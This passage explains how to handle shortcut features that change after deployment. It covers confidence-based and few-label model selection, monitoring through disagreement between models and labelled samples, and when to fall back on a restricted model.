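A builder can also keep two finished models and decide which to use for each case. *Confidence-Based Model Selection* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that shortcut-using and robust models have different strengths. On the two common groups in Waterbirds, an ordinary network scored 96.7% and 99.2%, while a robust network, trained with Just Train Twice, scored 93.0% and 95.4%. On the two rare groups, the ordinary network scored about 76% and the robust one about 87%.

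Their method, CosMoS, needs neither group labels nor labels from the new domain:

1. Calibrate each model on held-out data from the training domain.
2. Sort the new cases into clusters of about 50 that the models represent in similar ways.
3. For each cluster, use the model with the highest average confidence.

Clustering helps because a model's confidence in a single case is noisy. The table gives average accuracy over test sets that range from only common groups to only rare ones. Where there were two robust models, it shows the better one.

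| Dataset | Ordinary model | Robust model | Averaging the models' scores | Confidence, case by case | Confidence, by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 87.2% | 90.7% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| CelebA | 79.4% | 89.9% | 87.2% | 88.1% | 91.0% |
| MetaShift (photographs) | 82.4% | 82.3% | 82.6% | 82.6% | 83.8% |
| MultiNLI (text) | 81.4% | 80.7% | 82.0% | 81.9% | 81.6% |

On the three image datasets, choosing by cluster beat the best single model by 1.0 to 1.4 points. Choosing case by case did worse than the robust model alone on Waterbirds and CelebA, and tied with averaging the scores on Waterbirds and MetaShift. With two models and a yes-or-no target, following the more confident model gives the same answer as averaging their scores, so any improvement over averaging must come from the clusters. On the text dataset, the clusters did not match the groups, and using them lowered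 accuracy slightly.

Confidence is a poor guide when a shortcut has reversed. In the coloured-digits example, the full model is 96% confident when shape and colour agree and 75% confident when they conflict, while the restricted model is always 75% confident. After a reversal to 10%, shape and colour agree on 30% of the images, so the full model's average confidence is still 81%. Choosing the model with the higher average confidence over all the new images would therefore mean choosing the full model, which is now right 10% of the time. Calibration on the training domain can't prevent this, because the full model was already calibrated there.

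Chen and colleagues acknowledge that models may be poorly calibrated on new data, making their confidence estimates unreliable. Waterbirds is a more favourable case than the reversed digits because the birds are recognizable and the robust model can classify them with high confidence. Before relying on the selection rule, a builder can test for the calibration problem by running the rule on images with a reversed correlate. Chen and colleagues also advise against using the method when the shortcut is a protected attribute such as race or gender.

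### Using a few labels from the new domain

Even a few labels collected after deployment can reveal that a correlation has reversed when the model's confidence does not. If colour's agreement with the label has fallen from 90% to 10%, colour will match the label on about 2 of 20 labelled images instead of 18. When several features are uncertain, the builder can train a candidate model on each plausible set of features and use the new labels to choose among the models or combine them.

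Kostin and colleagues study this approach for linear regression. Their procedure first trains the candidates on the plentiful old data, then splits the new labelled cases into two halves:

1. On the first half, train a new model from scratch. Discard any candidate whose predictions differ from the new model's by more than the new model's likely error. If no candidate survives, use the new model.
2. On the second half, combine the surviving candidates into a weighted average that gives more weight to those with smaller errors.
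3. Discard candidates whose predictions are far from the average, and repeat until the list stops changing.

The first step guards against *negative transfer*, where the old data make predictions worse than the new labels alone would.

Whether a few labels are enough depends on how much the candidates' errors differ. Suppose candidate A predicts as well as possible, and the predictions of candidate B are off from A's by $\delta$ in every case. On average, B's squared error is larger by $\delta^2$. But random noise in the target, with standard deviation $\sigma$, changes the difference in any one case by about $2\delta\sigma$. Over $n$ labelled cases, the total difference is $n\delta^2$ and the noise in it is $2\delta\sigma\sqrt{n}$. The difference is twice the noise when

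$$n=\frac{16\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

The number of labels needed is thus inversely proportional to the gap between the errors. With $\sigma=1$, a gap of 0.5 requires 32 labels and a gap of 0.05 requires 320. If neither candidate is close to the best possible predictor, the noise doesn't shrink as much when the gap narrows, and small gaps require more labels than this.

In the skin-cancer example, the choice is between the full model and the model that leaves out the shifting symptom. If the noise is normally distributed, the difference between their errors reaches twice its standard error after about 350 labelled patients for a shift of 1.5, 45 for a shift of 2, and 4 for a shift of 4. A larger shift makes the wrong model more harmful, but it also takes fewer labels to detect the problem.

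Kostin and colleagues prove that no other procedure can remove this limit. When there are too few labels relative to the gap between two candidates, the data look almost the same whichever one is better, so any rule that picks one has a substantial chance of picking the worse one. Blending the two still leaves a substantial chance of an excess error of at least an eighth of the gap. But the loss from choosing wrongly is at most the gap, so it is small when the candidates are close.

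Medium shifts are the hardest to handle. In simulations of the skin-cancer example with four labelled patients, the procedure could not reliably discard the bad candidates, and it did worse than the stable model that leaves out the shifting symptom. Its performance fell further as the list of candidates grew. With eight patients the results were much closer to the stable model's, and for large shifts the procedure worked even when it started with every possible set of features. Causal knowledge is still useful after labels arrive because it shortens the list of candidates.

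The theory also requires a minimum number of labels, which grows with the number of features. Unlike the number needed to train from scratch, this minimum doesn't rise as the builder aims for smaller errors, provided one candidate is good enough.

Kostin and colleagues tested the procedure on data from a *light tunnel*, a laboratory device with a lamp, polarizing filters and sensors. They trained linear models on three domains with 10,000 cases each, then predicted a sensor reading in a fourth domain where they had changed another part of the device. The model trained on all the old data had the largest error, followed by anchor regression and invariant causal prediction. The new procedure had a low error with few labels. With more labels, it did better than picking the candidate with the smallest error on those labels.

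A second test was to predict the lamp's brightness from photographs taken inside the tunnel. The researchers built 21 candidates on top of CLIP, using ordinary training, invariant risk minimization and group DRO on every combination of three training domains. With all three domains, the methods produced very similar models that had large errors in the new domain. Their procedure did about as well as the best candidate when there were few labels from the new domain, and about as well as a newly trained model when there were more. Simply picking the best-scoring candidate sometimes did worse than using the new labels alone.

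Both tests used a well-understood device. The researchers estimated two settings in the procedure from the new data, using a method that worked well in practice but doesn't guarantee that the conditions of their theorem hold. Once local data are plentiful, the procedure may be unnecessary, because a model trained on those data alone can do as well.

### Noticing that a correlate has changed

A correlate can also change after the builder has adapted to a new domain, so someone has to keep checking it. The feature's distribution is the easiest thing to track, but tracking it can miss the change completely. If the labels are balanced and the link between colour and label reverses, half the images are still red and half green. The distribution can also change harmlessly, as when more patients have a symptom because more people are sick.

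It is more useful to measure how often the full and restricted models disagree, which takes no labels. On the coloured digits, they disagree on 30% of the images in training, 37.5% when colour is only as reliable as shape, and 70% when the correlation has reversed and colour is only 10% reliable. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, also base an alarm on disagreement between models. They report few false alarms when a shift does no harm, and tested the alarm on a large set of hospital records as well as standard benchmarks.

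The rate of disagreement between the models doesn't show which feature has changed. Suppose colour stays 90% reliable, but a new pen makes the digits harder to read and the accuracy of shape drops to 60%. The models now disagree on 42% of the images. Someone who assumed shape was still 75% reliable would calculate that colour had dropped to 66%, and might switch to the restricted model even though it is now much worse than the full one.

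Labels show how often the correlate matches the target. Suppose someone labels 50 randomly chosen images each month and raises an alarm if colour is wrong on 10 or more. The binomial distribution gives the chance of an alarm in a single month.

| Share of images where colour matches the label | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 90%, as in training | 2.5% |
| 85% | 21% |
| 75%, as reliable as shape | 84% |
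| 60% | 99.9% |

So fifty labels are enough to catch a change that matters, but not a slight one. Detecting the fall to 75% from disagreement alone would take about 340 unlabelled images. Repeated checks also raise the chance of at least one false alarm, to about 26% over 12 months without any change.

In medicine, labels often arrive late. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that hospitals often use substitutes, such as billing codes, laboratory results, or 30-day readmission in place of 90-day outcomes. A substitute needs its own checks, because the effect of a new billing rule could be mistaken for a change in the disease.

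The same paper recommends first testing whether the rate of each outcome has changed and, if it hasn't, testing whether the joint distribution of features and outcomes has changed. One can also compare the features separately among patients with and without the disease. If the disease has only become more common, its symptoms should look the same as before within each group. This comparison can show whether the symptoms themselves have changed, but it needs enough labelled patients in both groups.

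There is little evidence about how well monitoring works in live systems. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and nine tested it in live use. Existing systems automate much of the detection of problems, but people still do much of the work of investigating them and deciding how to respond.

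### When to fall back on the restricted model

An alarm is a reason to collect more labels, but it doesn't by itself mean that the restricted model is better. If colour is wrong on 10 of 50 images, the best estimate of its reliability is 80%, still above the 75% for shape.

For a yes-or-no target, the most useful cases to label are those where the two models disagree. One model is right in each such case, so the restricted model is more accurate overall if it is right in more than half of the disagreements. If colour's reliability has dropped to 60%, the restricted model will be right in two-thirds of them. Showing that this is more than half would take about 70 labelled disagreements, compared with about 160 images chosen at random. These labels can't replace the monthly random sample, because they give no information about cases where both models are wrong.

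While the labels come in, the restricted model can be a sensible stopgap. It loses 15 points of accuracy if the alarm is false but gains 65 points if colour has reversed to 10%, so it is more accurate on average if the chance of such a reversal is above 18.75%. A large jump in disagreement, together with news that the supplier has changed the colours, would probably justify switching at once.

The restricted model is a safe fallback only if its features still predict the outcome. A change of scanner may make both models fail, in which case switching between them won't help. The person monitoring them should therefore track the restricted model's accuracy on the random sample too, and send cases to a human expert if that accuracy falls too far.

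After confirming that a correlate's relation to the outcome has changed, the builder can relearn it from the new labels and return to a full model. This is worthwhile if the new relation is likely to last longer than it takes to learn. A hospital that waits 90 days for outcomes can adapt to a new recording system that will stay in place for years, but it can't keep up with a relation that changes every month. In that case, a restricted model that leaves out the correlate is the better permanent choice.
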